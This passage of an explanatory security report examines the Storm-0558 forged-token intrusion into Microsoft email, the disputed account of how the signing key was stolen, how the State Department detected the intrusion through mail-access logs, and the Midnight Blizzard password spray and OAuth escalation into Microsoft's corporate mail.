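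Microsoft's confidence is well founded for its own services. None of its systems signed organisations' tokens with a consumer key, so any such token in its logs had to be a forgery. Its investigators could search for these tokens in both its work and personal systems, and they also obtained the program the hackers used to sign tokens. Its evidence has a gap before mid-May because Microsoft kept its logs only briefly.

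There is much less evidence about outside companies' applications. These applications check tokens on their own servers and need only the list of public keys from Microsoft. A forger could have made a token offline and sent it directly to the application without Microsoft seeing it. Application owners could have searched their logs for the stolen key's identifier, but Wiz found that most did not record it.

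Wiz also warned that some applications might still accept the key after Microsoft had revoked it, because they kept their own copies of the key list. Applications that refreshed the list daily, as Microsoft advised, would have dropped the key quickly. But hackers who had already entered an application could have created another way in, such as a separate access key, that revoking Microsoft's key would not have removed.

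The hackers probably stuck to email. The scripts Microsoft found were for downloading mail, and most of the group's earlier campaigns had also targeted email accounts. Microsoft thinks the hackers deliberately kept the operation small to avoid detection, which is plausible because each extra victim made discovery more likely. But the conclusion that they left outside companies' applications alone depends mainly on their known habits, because most of the logs that could confirm it do not exist.

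## How was the signing key stolen?

No public account establishes how or when Storm-0558 got the signing key. The Cyber Safety Review Board reached this conclusion in March 2024, and nothing made public since has changed it. At a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing that June (*A Cascade of Security Failures*, 2024), Congressman Bennie Thompson said nobody yet knew how the hackers had reached the key. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the company's own explanation "a theory, a hypothesis". Microsoft last amended that explanation on 12 March 2024, and that version was still online in June 2026.

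Microsoft created the key in 2016, and the hackers were using it by mid-May 2023, so they could have stolen it at any time in those seven years. Microsoft's explanation starts in 2021, when the same group spent several months inside its corporate network.

### The laptop from Affirmed Networks

In March 2020 Microsoft announced that it was buying Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G mobile networks, and it completed the purchase on 23 April. According to the Board, Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had by then broken into the laptop of an Affirmed engineer, chosen for their knowledge of 5G and networking. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account and let the laptop connect to its network without noticing the hackers.

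The hackers then captured one of the engineer's login tokens and replayed it, meaning they presented it to Microsoft's network themselves. The token was genuine, unlike the ones the group forged in 2023. Because it was a bearer token, the hackers could use it to act as the engineer.

Microsoft says this intrusion took place between April and August 2021. The hackers opened various documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. Microsoft judged that they were looking for information about how it manages Azure and about its identity systems. It believes they reached sensitive authentication data.

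If the hackers chose the engineer only for knowledge of 5G, they gained access to Microsoft by luck. But they may have known about the purchase. The Board warned that hackers can target a small company after a larger one announces that it is buying it, because the small company's security is often weaker. In this case they would have had only four weeks between the announcement and the completion of the deal.

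About a year passed between the purchase and the earliest date Microsoft gives for the intrusion. Neither Microsoft nor the Board has explained what the hackers did with the laptop during that year.

Microsoft had only a loose process for checking the companies it bought. It told the Board that it used monitoring tools to look for hackers "where applicable", depending on the risk and the terms of the deal, and that its auditors might examine the company afterwards. Smith told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Microsoft was appointing a deputy security chief solely for integrating acquired companies.

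Microsoft thinks the 2021 intrusion probably led to the one in 2023, but it has no direct evidence of a connection. Its main reason is that it knows of no other time when Storm-0558 was in its network. The theory is a reasonable starting point because the hackers were clearly interested in identity systems. But reading documents about an identity system is very different from having its key, and a group that tries hard to avoid detection may have broken in at other times without Microsoft knowing.

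### The crash-dump theory

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published an account of how the key could have become accessible to the engineer. Its signing systems run in an isolated production network. Staff who work there have passed background checks, log in with dedicated accounts from specially secured computers, and cannot use email or browse the web. The corporate network, which the hackers had entered, allows both. Keys should never move from the production network to the corporate one.

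According to the post, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left behind a crash dump, a snapshot of the failed program that engineers use to diagnose the failure. Microsoft's software normally removes keys and other sensitive data from these snapshots, but a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in a certain order, left the signing key in.

Microsoft's systems did not detect the key in the dump. Staff thought the file was harmless and moved it to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where a scanner for stray passwords and keys also missed it. Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account that had access to that environment. Microsoft called this the "most probable mechanism" of the theft.

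The evidence for these steps varies a great deal, and Microsoft has since changed its account of several of them.

| Step in Microsoft's account | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 | Microsoft's word, without published records |
| The crash dump contained the key | None. Microsoft has found no such dump |
| A race condition left the key in the dump | Withdrawn. Microsoft now says the bug affected whether the dump could leave the signing environment |
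| Staff moved the dump to the corporate network | None. Microsoft now says only that its rules did not prohibit this |
| Scanners missed the key | None for this dump, though Microsoft has since found limitations in its scanners |
| Storm-0558 took over an engineer's account | **Good.** Microsoft investigated this intrusion, and the Board described it in detail |
| The account had access to the debugging environment | Microsoft's word, which it has not withdrawn |
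| The hackers copied the dump | None. Microsoft had not kept the logs that might have shown it |

Microsoft therefore had good evidence that the hackers had taken over the engineer's account, but no evidence that the key had ever been anywhere the account could access.

Readers in September 2023 could not easily have known this. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft itself, but it presented the earlier steps as findings and wrote that its investigation "has concluded". Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft had "discovered" how the hackers exploited a rare combination of events. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* was more cautious, praising Microsoft's openness but saying that Microsoft's post raised as many questions as it answered.

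The theory's timing is possible but hard to explain. The supposed leak came a month after Microsoft had planned to retire the key, and two years before the first known forgeries. Until 2022 the key would have worked only for personal accounts. The hackers may have kept it until it became more useful, or used it on personal accounts without anyone noticing. They may also have stolen it much later, in some other way.

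The theory also implies that the signing program held the key in ordinary memory, because a snapshot of the program could not have contained a key that never left a hardware security module. The Board concluded that Microsoft had not protected its consumer keys well enough and recommended isolated storage, although it accepted that conventional modules may not be practical for the largest services. This criticism holds however the hackers got in, because they apparently signed the forged tokens with their own program. To do that, they needed a copy of the key, not just access to a Microsoft machine that could sign tokens for them.

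### Six months to a correction

Soon after publishing the post, Microsoft realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. In November 2023 it told the Board that the post was inaccurate and that it was considering whether to publish an update.

The Board kept asking, and in one written reply Microsoft said that describing how it was considering the matter would disclose "attorney-client privileged information". On 5 March 2024, Microsoft told the Board that it intended to publish an update soon, and did so on 12 March, eight days before the date on the Board's report.

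Microsoft placed the correction above the original post, which it left unchanged. In the correction, Microsoft acknowledged that it had not found the dump and revised its explanations of the race condition and the debugging rules. But it kept its "leading hypothesis" that operational errors had let key material leave the signing environment and that the hackers had then reached it in the debugging environment through the engineer's account.

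This version has the same beginning and end as the September one but leaves out how the key got from one network to the other. The key could have moved in a backup or some other file instead of a crash dump. The Board reported that Microsoft now considered the crash-dump theory no more probable than the alternatives, and that it had found no other evidence of anyone moving the key improperly. It's hard to see why Microsoft still favoured the debugging environment, unless it has unpublished evidence.

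Anyone who reads only Microsoft's earlier material could still get the wrong impression. In April 2026, Microsoft's July 2023 analysis still carried a September 2023 note in which the company said it had completed a comprehensive investigation of how Storm-0558 acquired the key.

At the hearing, Congressman Clay Higgins asked why the correction had taken six months. Smith said he had asked his staff the same question when he read the Board's report, and they had told him that the change in the theory gave customers nothing useful to act on. Smith later conceded to another member that Microsoft should have updated the post again.

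His staff had a point, since Microsoft had to make the repairs and customers had no software to fix. But customers needed to know whether Microsoft had found the security hole to decide how much sensitive correspondence to entrust to Exchange Online. The Board made much the same argument and sharply criticised the delay.

### The 46 hypotheses

Microsoft began looking for the thieves' route long before it published the crash-dump theory. By the end of 27 June 2023, it was highly confident that the hackers had forged tokens with a stolen key. Its incident responders, threat analysts and security engineers then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key could have got out. Microsoft assigned teams to each hypothesis and, according to the Board, told them to try to prove three things:

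- how the theft had happened
- that it could no longer happen in the same way
- that Microsoft would detect it if it happened today

This was a sensible plan because a team could block a possible route and set an alarm on it without knowing whether the hackers had used it. If the real route was among the 46, Microsoft might have closed it without recognising it, but the plan offered no protection against a route that nobody had thought of.

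The Board described only a few of the hypotheses. One was that the hackers had a quantum computer powerful enough to break public-key cryptography, which would have let them work out the private key from the published public key without breaking into anything. Their later actions make this very unlikely. They could have used such a computer to work out a current key for organisations' accounts, instead of relying on an old consumer key and a mistake in Exchange Online. They would also have had little reason to turn to phishing when Microsoft revoked the key.

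Another hypothesis was that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it in 2016. Microsoft investigated possible insiders, found no evidence of this, and considers insider involvement unlikely. It also found no sign that anyone had broken into the signing system from outside, and it looked for evidence of an unauthorised device on the corporate network.

After re-examining the 2021 intrusion, Microsoft began scanning its whole network for copies of the key. The scan and the wider investigation were still going on when the Board finished its review, nine months after Microsoft discovered the forgeries.

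The stolen key was inactive, which is a small clue to how the hackers got it. Once investigators knew about the key, they could easily recognise tokens forged with it. Hackers with free access to the signing system would probably have taken a current key, because its forgeries would have been harder to tell from genuine tokens. This suggests that they found an old copy somewhere else, which fits Microsoft's leading hypothesis but also many others. It is only an inference, and the hackers may have had other reasons, unknown to outsiders, for using this key.

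### Did it begin with SolarWinds?

On 7 August 2023, a month before Microsoft published the crash-dump theory, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese* that he believed the theft "all traces back to SolarWinds". The Russian hackers in the SolarWinds campaign had read Microsoft's source code. Chinese hackers had separately exploited a different flaw in SolarWinds' software, and Schneier had heard from "informed government officials" that these hackers had used it to break into Microsoft and read source code, including Azure's.

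This conjecture rests on officials whom Schneier did not name and a break-in that Microsoft has not confirmed. Even if the officials were right, access to the source code would not fully explain how the hackers got the key. Source code would not normally contain a signing key, though it might have shown them which programs used the key and where Microsoft kept it. Google reported that the hackers who broke into its systems in 2009 wanted that sort of information.

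Code stolen in 2020 might also have shown that Microsoft's libraries did not check which identity system a key belonged to, since that omission dates from 2018. But Microsoft did not introduce the mistake that made Exchange Online accept consumer keys until 2022, so the stolen code could not have revealed it.

Public evidence that Chinese hackers had entered Microsoft through SolarWinds' software would strengthen the conjecture. Investigators would also need to link that break-in to Storm-0558, since China has several hacking groups, and show that the hackers took either the key or something that led them to it. The public evidence so far suggests a different route. The 2021 intrusion, the only earlier one by Storm-0558 that Microsoft knows of, began with the Affirmed engineer's laptop. If Schneier is right, Microsoft either missed another break-in or did not attribute it to Storm-0558.

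### Why it matters that nobody knows

If the crash-dump theory had been correct, Microsoft would have known what to repair. In September 2023, it said it had corrected the race condition, the failure to notice keys in crash dumps and the failure of its scanner. It also now bars staff from taking crash dumps out of the production environment. These repairs were worth making, but they protect the current keys only against routes Microsoft has thought of. If the hackers used another route, it may still be open. The September repairs were also incomplete, because in March 2024 Microsoft reported that it was still finding limitations in its scanners.

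The hackers may also have taken more than one key or reached other sensitive data. The Board described both possibilities as unresolved. CISA found that Microsoft's public statements left unclear whether hackers could have reached internal servers or more key material. In the crash-dump theory, a single file leaked, but hackers who had found a place where Microsoft kept keys could have copied several keys.

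Microsoft limited this danger in the summer of 2023 by replacing its other signing keys, for organisations as well as consumers. Any older key the hackers had should therefore have stopped working on Microsoft's services. Replacing the keys does not help if the hackers can get back in and steal the new ones, although Microsoft issued those from infrastructure it considered safer. It also does not recover any other information they may have taken.

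Finding the answer now would probably require records that no longer exist. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys and keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Two years might not have been enough here, because the stolen key's certificate expired on 4 April 2021, and a company counting from that date could have deleted the logs ten weeks before the State Department told Microsoft about the intrusion. The Board also suggested keeping some especially valuable logs for at least ten years, which would have covered the key's whole life.

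## Why did a customer notice the 2023 intrusion before Microsoft?

The State Department found the intrusion because it had paid for a detailed log of who opened its email and had set up its own alert based on that log. Microsoft had records that would have exposed the forged tokens, but it did not compare them until the department called.

On Thursday 15 June 2023, the department's security analysts noticed unusual access to its mail systems. The next day they saw several alerts from a rule they had written themselves and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but they investigated, rated the event as moderate and contacted Microsoft the same day.

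They worked through a holiday weekend and by Monday had confirmed that hackers had entered six accounts. They quickly saw that the targeted staff were all supporting Blinken's trip to Beijing, which helped them narrow the search.

### What the rule compared

The Big Yellow Taxi rule used the MailItemsAccessed log. Exchange Online adds an entry to this log when someone opens an item in a mailbox, and the entry includes the ID of the application they used. For most mailboxes, only a few applications do this regularly, such as Outlook, a phone's mail app and perhaps an archiving program. The department had listed every application that opened its mail and recorded how each one usually behaved, so it could flag anything different. In June the rule detected an application that did not normally open mail there, according to CISA and the FBI's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting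 Outlook Online* (2023).

This method works no matter how good the forgery is, because hackers who use a forged token to get past the login still have to open the mail. After simulating the theft, CISA concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed them.

The department's analysts had three years' experience with unusual mailbox access when they designed the alerts. *Gharun Lacy*, the Service to America Medals citation for the official who led the team, says the team had begun building such alerts years earlier, after previous incidents. Award citations can exaggerate, but the Cyber Safety Review Board also credited the department's preparation.

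Even this log did not lead the department to all 13 of its compromised accounts. The department found one of them only by analysing a server that the hackers had rented. The government had obtained a copy of the server's disk by serving legal papers on the American hosting company.

### A log that cost extra

The department could read MailItemsAccessed because it had a G5 licence, the government version of Microsoft's E5 subscription. Customers with the cheaper E3 subscription got some logs, but none that recorded when someone read an individual message, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products and licences. The Board found that few of the other victims, if any, had bought the premium logs.

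Microsoft told one victim with an E3 licence about the break-in, but the customer's security company, Volexity, could find no trace of it. Volexity's president, Steven Adair, said the incident was "invisible to us with the data at our disposal", according to SC Media's *Email hack prompts call for Microsoft to make security logs free*. Senator Ron Wyden compared Microsoft's pricing of security logs to selling a car and charging extra for the seatbelts. Microsoft said it was "evaluating feedback".

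Microsoft has also pointed out that logs do not prevent attacks. The hackers stole a great deal of email from the State Department even though it had the best logs on sale. But without those logs they would probably have continued for longer, since none of the other 21 organisations is known to have reported the intrusion.

### Why the forgeries looked normal to Microsoft

Exchange Online checked each token's signature without consulting the identity system, so it had no routine way to detect that it was accepting tokens the identity system had never issued.

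Microsoft's investigators soon recognised Storm-0558 from its servers and methods. They knew that the group had been stealing and reusing genuine tokens since at least August 2021, so they reasonably but wrongly assumed that it had done so again, probably with malware on employees' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), acting on Microsoft's early advice, lost two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, particularly Apple ones.

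According to Microsoft, its analysts began to find the real explanation when they saw that the hackers were using Exchange Online's own internal credentials. They searched the identity system's logs for the Entra ID tokens behind these credentials and found no match. This suggested that the tokens were forged, and the analysts suspected that the hackers had stolen a signing key for organisations' accounts. On 26 June, ten days after the State Department's call, they discovered that the key came from the consumer system.

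Microsoft could have automatically compared the tokens being used with the tokens it had issued. In a method called stateful validation, the identity system gives each token a unique number and stores that number in a database. Services then reject any token whose number is not in the database. Hackers who have stolen a signing key can still sign a token, but they cannot add its number to the database without breaking into that as well. The drawbacks are that services have to consult the database and that the method cannot protect outside companies' applications that check Microsoft's tokens themselves.

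An easier method is to include a secret detail in every genuine token and raise an alarm when a token arrives without it. A careful forger might notice the detail and copy it, so the Board recommended this method only as an extra warning.

The stolen key was inactive, so Microsoft could have used an even simpler alarm. An alert for new tokens signed with inactive keys could have caught the hackers on their first day, even though Microsoft did not yet know that Exchange Online was accepting consumer keys for organisations' mail.

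Once Microsoft knew what to look for, it could spot similar activity. CISA imitated the email theft in a test tenant, and when it contacted Microsoft about the test, the company said it had already seen the activity.

### What the other victims could not see

Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the intrusion on 23 June. It first dated the theft of data to 21 June, two days earlier. Audit logs that Microsoft later supplied showed that the hackers had been in the department's data since at least 6 June.

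Commerce could not have corrected the date on its own. Microsoft turned on premium logging for victims who lacked it, but this captured only later activity. For most of the earlier period, there were no detailed records of who had read which messages, because Microsoft had not collected them for customers without the licence.

Microsoft had other logs, which its own security teams used to track hackers. Commerce asked for them so it could make its own assessment and check whether the hackers had reached its subordinate bureaus. Microsoft gave Commerce parts of the relevant audit logs and a list of internet addresses to search for. The Board found that gaps in this information prevented Commerce from making a complete assessment.

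The UK victims also had no premium logs, so the NCSC struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, and nobody has established how many emails the hackers took from British organisations. These victims relied on Microsoft for evidence, even though its failures had let the hackers in. Nothing suggests that Microsoft misled them, but the first date it gave for the Commerce intrusion was wrong by at least 15 days.

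### Warnings that looked like spam

Microsoft began notifying affected organisations around 19 June and individuals around 4 July. It sent individuals text messages, emails to their recovery addresses and pop-up notices in an authenticator app. Some people took these for spam and ignored them. Any company sending such warnings faces this problem, because password thieves commonly send messages that say an account has been hacked and ask the recipient to act.

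Congressman Don Bacon received an email from Microsoft prompting him to change his password. He thought it looked strange, so he avoided the link and changed the password directly, but a new password does not protect against forged tokens. He did not learn that hackers had read his personal email until the FBI contacted him a month later. Microsoft eventually sent him a second email with details of the intrusion.

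On 11 July, Microsoft announced that, as far as it could tell, customers it had not contacted were unaffected. Customers who had deleted Microsoft's warning as spam could easily have concluded from this that they were unaffected.

Privacy law also slowed the warnings. The intruders had stolen some government employees' personal email, but Microsoft could not legally give the employees' names to their employers. It suggested that the government obtain a warrant. On 10 July it gave the FBI a list of affected US accounts, and by 25 July the FBI had identified nearly all the owners. When agents found that some victims still did not know, the FBI decided to notify every owner it had identified. The NCSC also had difficulty getting names, and it individually briefed the British victims whose cases were most sensitive.

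Microsoft named the Commerce Department as a victim in its first public announcement, without warning the department beforehand.

### Who has the logs now

On 19 July 2023, eight days after disclosing the intrusion, Microsoft announced that it would give customers of its standard audit service many of the logs it had previously charged extra for. *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* promised detailed records of email access and more than 30 other types of log data, starting that September. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said in the announcement that CISA and Microsoft had been working on this for over a year. CISA had therefore seen the need for better logs well before Storm-0558 was caught, and the embarrassment of the intrusion probably made Microsoft act sooner.

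| | Standard service before | Standard service after the change | Premium service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of who opened which email | No | Yes | Yes |
| Default storage | 90 days | 180 days | One year, with an option of up to ten |

The rollout took months. Tony Redmond wrote in *Enable the MailItemsAccessed Event for Exchange Online Mailboxes* (September 2023) that E3 customers could now record email access, but that some would first have to correct their mailboxes' audit settings. In early 2024, after a six-month pilot, CISA announced that all federal agencies using Microsoft's audit service would get the wider logs whatever their licence, and that Microsoft would switch them on automatically. But Microsoft told customers that they still had to enable logs of email and SharePoint searches, which can reveal what an intruder was looking for.

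Keeping logs for 180 days by default would have covered all the known email theft in 2023. It would not have covered the SolarWinds campaign, because FireEye first became suspicious about eight months after the first backdoored updates. US federal agencies must keep Microsoft's audit logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in cheaper, slower storage, so they still have to copy the logs elsewhere or arrange longer storage with Microsoft.

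Customers also have to analyse the log. The Board heard that few organisations with access to MailItemsAccessed had studied it in detail, because it is huge, and that smaller ones would find this difficult. Ready-made rules help a little. The security company Elastic publishes one, *Suspicious Microsoft 365 Mail Access by ClientAppId*, that runs every five minutes and flags any application that has opened a mailbox for the first time in ten days. Somebody still has to decide which alerts to pursue, as the State Department's analysts did in June 2023.

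Both this rule and the simplest version of the State Department's look only for unfamiliar applications, so they would miss intruders who use the customer's existing ones, as the SolarWinds hackers did. Analysts also need to know how each familiar application normally behaves. The log can also have gaps. According to Elastic's *Excessive Microsoft 365 Mailbox Items Accessed*, Microsoft may throttle logging for a mailbox when someone opens more than 1,000 items in 24 hours. Investigators may then be unable to list everything an intruder read.

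### How quickly the other intrusions came to light

| Intrusion | First known access | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, during the SolarWinds campaign | Late November 2020 | Microsoft | A few weeks |
| Corporate network, through the Affirmed engineer | April 2021 | Not public | Not public, though the hackers had access until August |
| Support agent's computer | Second half of May 2021 | Microsoft | About six weeks at most |
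| Customers' email, with forged tokens | 15 May 2023 | **The State Department** | About a month |
| Executives' email | November 2023 | Microsoft | At least six weeks |

These times are minimums because they start from the earliest access investigators could find. The figure for the forged tokens is especially uncertain because Microsoft kept its logs only briefly.

By this measure, the State Department was no slower than Microsoft usually is, although it was watching only its own mail. Microsoft found most of the intruders in its own network, where it could notice unusual activity in its employees' accounts. In 2023 the hackers read customers' mail without using any Microsoft employee's account, and people who knew which applications normally opened that mail were best placed to notice.

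## How did a test account lead to executives' email and source code?

In November 2023 Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. Late that month, the Russian group Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old account in one of Microsoft's test tenants. From there the hackers reached the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion until 12 January 2024. The hackers also used secrets from the stolen messages to get into source code, which the same group had reached by other means during the SolarWinds campaign.

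The hackers took over a real account and application and used permissions that someone at Microsoft had granted, so they did not need a signing key, unlike the Chinese hackers.

### A guessed password

A login system can resist guessing by locking an account after several wrong passwords and by flagging any internet address with failed logins to many accounts. The hackers avoided both defences. Microsoft reported that they targeted a small number of accounts and made few attempts. They also sent their guesses through residential proxies, which route traffic through internet addresses that ordinary people use. The attempts would have looked much like a few people in different places mistyping their passwords.

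The account did not require a second factor, so the hackers needed only the password to log in. Microsoft has not said what the password was or how many guesses they needed, but a password spray normally works only on common or predictable passwords.

Microsoft wrote that company policy would require a second factor if the same team set up the tenant today. It therefore had a rule but had not applied it to this older tenant. In its first announcement, on 19 January, Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to its old systems immediately, even where this disrupted the business. The promise suggests that fear of disruption was one reason it had not done so earlier.

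Microsoft also wrote that the attack did not result from a vulnerability in its products. This is true in the narrow sense that the hackers exploited poor settings rather than faulty code. That offers little reassurance to customers, who have to get the same settings right and know them less well than Microsoft does.

### From the test tenant to the corporate one

The way OAuth applications work across tenants let the hackers get beyond the test tenant they had broken into, which should have given them only test data.

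An application that works in several tenants has a registration in its home tenant, and that registration holds the application's secrets, such as passwords. Each tenant that uses the application also has a local entry for it, called a service principal, which records what the application may do there. Suppose a payroll company registers an application in its own tenant, and a hospital allows the application to read staff calendars. The hospital controls the permissions, but the payroll company's registration holds the passwords, so anyone who can add a password to that registration can log in to the hospital's tenant as the application.

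Microsoft was in the position of both companies. Someone had given an old test application "elevated access" to Microsoft's corporate environment. Microsoft has not said what the application was for or who approved the access.

Microsoft described the rest of the route in a few sentences. Two security companies published detailed attempts to fill in the gaps, SpecterOps in *Microsoft Breach* (Robbins, 2024) and Wiz in *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*.

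| Step | What Microsoft disclosed | What outsiders inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the test tenant | The hackers guessed the password of an account without a second factor | The account could add secrets to applications, so it probably belonged to an administrator or to the application's owner |
| Take over the old test application | The hackers "compromised" it | They added a secret of their own |
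| Create more applications | The hackers created additional malicious ones | Wiz assumed they did this in the test tenant, where Microsoft was less likely to notice |
| Create a user in the corporate tenant | The user consented to the new applications | The consent created a service principal for each application in the corporate tenant |
| Give the new applications access to mail | The old application granted them full_access_as_app | **The old application had almost unlimited power in the corporate tenant** |
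| Read the mail | The new applications logged in to Exchange Online | None needed |

According to Microsoft, the old application, not the new user, granted the other applications access to mail. Robbins inferred that the old application probably had a permission called AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All. An application could otherwise grant this access only if it had one of three top administrator roles, which he thought less likely.

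With this permission, an application can grant any permission to any application, including itself, without the usual approval. Starting with this permission alone, the hackers could have given the old application the right to create users, created a user, and then given the new applications access to every mailbox.

An administrator checking a list of these permissions could easily worry about the wrong one, because their names are a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Robbins pointed out that an application with only Directory.ReadWrite.All cannot grant itself other permissions, even though the name sounds more powerful.

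Wiz's answer was partly different. It reasoned that the new user must have been an administrator, because only an administrator can consent to an application that reads everyone's mail. It therefore suggested that the old application might have had permission to create users, make them administrators, create applications and grant permissions.

Robbins's version is simpler and fits Microsoft's wording better. If the old application granted access to mail, the new user needed only to consent to some harmless permission. But both analyses rest on the same few sentences from Microsoft, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Practical 365, a website for administrators of Microsoft's products, recommended Robbins's analysis but warned that nobody could be sure it was right.

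In either version, the hackers could have done far more than read mail. Robbins concluded that they had "complete, unmitigated control" of the corporate tenant. Microsoft's guidance described only how they used their access to read mail.

A second factor on the test account would probably have stopped this attack. The application's permission seems to me the worse mistake only because it would have helped any intruder. It made the security of the whole corporate tenant depend on a test tenant that Microsoft protected less carefully. Microsoft also knew the danger from the SolarWinds campaign, in which the same group had added its own passwords to customers' OAuth applications.

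### Six weeks in the mailboxes

The hackers could have opened any mailbox in the corporate tenant. Microsoft said they had opened a "very small percentage" and taken some emails and attached documents. It would not say how many accounts that was, according to *Microsoft admits Russian state hack still not contained* (Bajak, 2024). Microsoft has more than 200,000 employees, so even 0.1% of mailboxes would be more than 200.

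The hackers first looked for information about themselves. Rappler (2024) reported that they targeted security researchers who had been investigating the group. Such information is useful because it could show the hackers which of their habits Microsoft can recognise, so that they could change them.

Microsoft found the intrusion by examining its audit logs and its logs of Exchange Web Services, an interface that programs use to read mail. It had made the same kind of audit logs available to more customers in 2023.

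Microsoft's guidance for customers listed several ready-made alerts for this kind of attack, including one for an application that suddenly reads large numbers of emails and another for any application that receives full_access_as_app. Microsoft did not say whether it had been using these alerts on its own tenant, or why more than six weeks passed before anyone noticed the intrusion.

Microsoft cut off the hackers' access to the mailboxes on about 13 January, soon after it discovered the intrusion, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2024), a report to the US financial regulator.

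The group also targeted other organisations, and Microsoft began warning them. On 24 January Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a cloud-computing company, disclosed that the same hackers had broken into its systems. According to its securities filing, it had learned of the break-in on 12 December, a month before Microsoft discovered the hackers in its own email. Bajak reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would not say who had told it.

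### Secrets in the stolen mail

The attackers still had the stolen messages after they lost access to the mailboxes. Some of the messages contained passwords, certificates or authentication keys, including ones that customers had sent to Microsoft.

People probably emailed many of these secrets while asking for technical help. For example, a customer whose application stopped working might paste its settings into a message to Microsoft and forget that they include a key. The key would then stay in the mailbox long after Microsoft solved the problem.

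On 8 March, Microsoft announced that the hackers had used information from the emails to access some of its source code repositories and internal systems. An engineer's working password or access key might have been enough to get in, but Microsoft has not said what kind of secret the hackers used or which internal systems they entered.

Microsoft said that in February the hackers also increased some parts of the attack, such as password sprays, to as much as ten times January's already high level. It gave no absolute numbers and did not say whether any of the new password guesses succeeded.

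This was a change from November, when the hackers had limited their password guesses to avoid detection. By February Microsoft had publicly identified them, so they had less reason to hide. Microsoft thought they might also be using the stolen mail to work out where to attack.

Microsoft was blunter with investors, warning in its *Form 8-K/A* (2024), which amended the January filing, that "further unauthorized access may occur". In both filings, it said that the incident had not had a material impact on its operations, and that it had not yet determined whether a material impact on its finances was likely. "Material" here means important to investors. A theft of government correspondence could be very serious for the governments concerned but make little difference to Microsoft's profits.

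### What Microsoft revised in March

In January, a week after detecting the intrusion, Microsoft said it had no evidence that the attackers had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. Its March update covered only some of these.

| | 19 January 2024 | 8 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | No evidence of access | **Revised:** the hackers had reached some repositories |
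| Customer environments | No evidence of access | No evidence that hackers had compromised "Microsoft-hosted customer-facing systems" |
| Production systems | No evidence of access | Not mentioned by that name, though the hackers had reached some "internal systems" |
| AI systems | No evidence of access | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's January statement about source code may have been accurate at the time. It described the evidence "to date", and Microsoft has not said when the hackers first entered the repositories. Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, accused Microsoft of making "misleading statements" about its breaches. His accusation looks weak on this point because Microsoft corrected itself after seven weeks, much sooner than it corrected the crash-dump theory.

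Yoran and others had a better case when they complained that Microsoft was too secretive. A spokesman would not tell Bajak what code the hackers had accessed, and Microsoft does not appear to have said since. After the SolarWinds intrusion, Microsoft named three products whose code the hackers had downloaded and said that nobody had changed any code. In March 2024 it did not name any products or say whether the hackers had copied code or could have altered it.

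Microsoft has neither repeated nor withdrawn its January statement about AI systems. Neither the amended filing nor its spokespeople's statements to journalists between June and August 2024 mention them. This silence is not evidence that the hackers reached any AI systems. But the January statement came from the first week of the investigation, and later disclosures superseded the assurance about source code in the same sentence.

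In January Microsoft said it had no evidence of "any access to customer environments". By March its claim covered only the systems that it hosted for customers. A hacker who logs in to a customer's tenant with that customer's stolen password has entered a customer environment, but Microsoft could reasonably say that its own hosting systems were not compromised. At least one such login took place, at the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

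Microsoft does not appear to have announced when it got rid of the hackers. Bajak reported that it was still trying to evict them in March. Microsoft could block them from the mailboxes fairly easily because it controlled the applications they were using. But to stop them from using stolen secrets, Microsoft and its customers had to find and replace every secret in the stolen mail.

### The emergency directive

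In its emergency directive *ED 24-02* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA called the theft of federal agencies' correspondence with Microsoft "a grave and unacceptable risk" to those agencies. It said the hackers were using login details from the stolen emails to get, or try to get, into Microsoft customers' systems.

Civilian federal agencies must obey such directives, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. CISA and Microsoft had notified every agency whose stolen correspondence they had identified. The directive did not name these agencies or give their number.

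Agencies that knew of an exposed password, key or token had to deal with it immediately. By 30 April they also had to:

- reset the credentials of any application connected with the exposed secret
- switch off such applications if they no longer needed them
- search their login records for signs that someone had misused the secret

Because of the break-in at their supplier, all the affected agencies, including those with no known exposed secrets, had to review their stolen emails and assess the possible damage. This was sensible, because an automated search for passwords can miss one described in an ordinary sentence.

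Microsoft agreed to provide metadata, such as who sent an email and when, for the messages that contained secrets. It would do the same for all the stolen federal correspondence if a government task force asked. CISA promised to tell agencies how to get the contents.

CISA (2024) published the directive on 11 April, three days after agencies' first progress reports were due, so the agencies had evidently received it earlier.

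### What customers learned, and when

The best-documented use of a customer's stolen credentials was at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Gorrivan, Tarabay and Gorelick (2024) reported in Bloomberg that the hackers found a set of the department's credentials in the stolen mail. Around January, they used them to enter a test environment in the department's Microsoft cloud account for one second.

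Officials thought the hackers were probably checking whether the credentials worked so they could break into the department's network later. The department changed these credentials and others across its Microsoft systems. It found no sign that the hackers had taken other credentials or sensitive email.

But the department did not learn of the intrusion until March, so the hackers may have had a working password for about two months before anyone changed it. Microsoft's warning came too late to limit the damage, which was small because the hackers did not go further.

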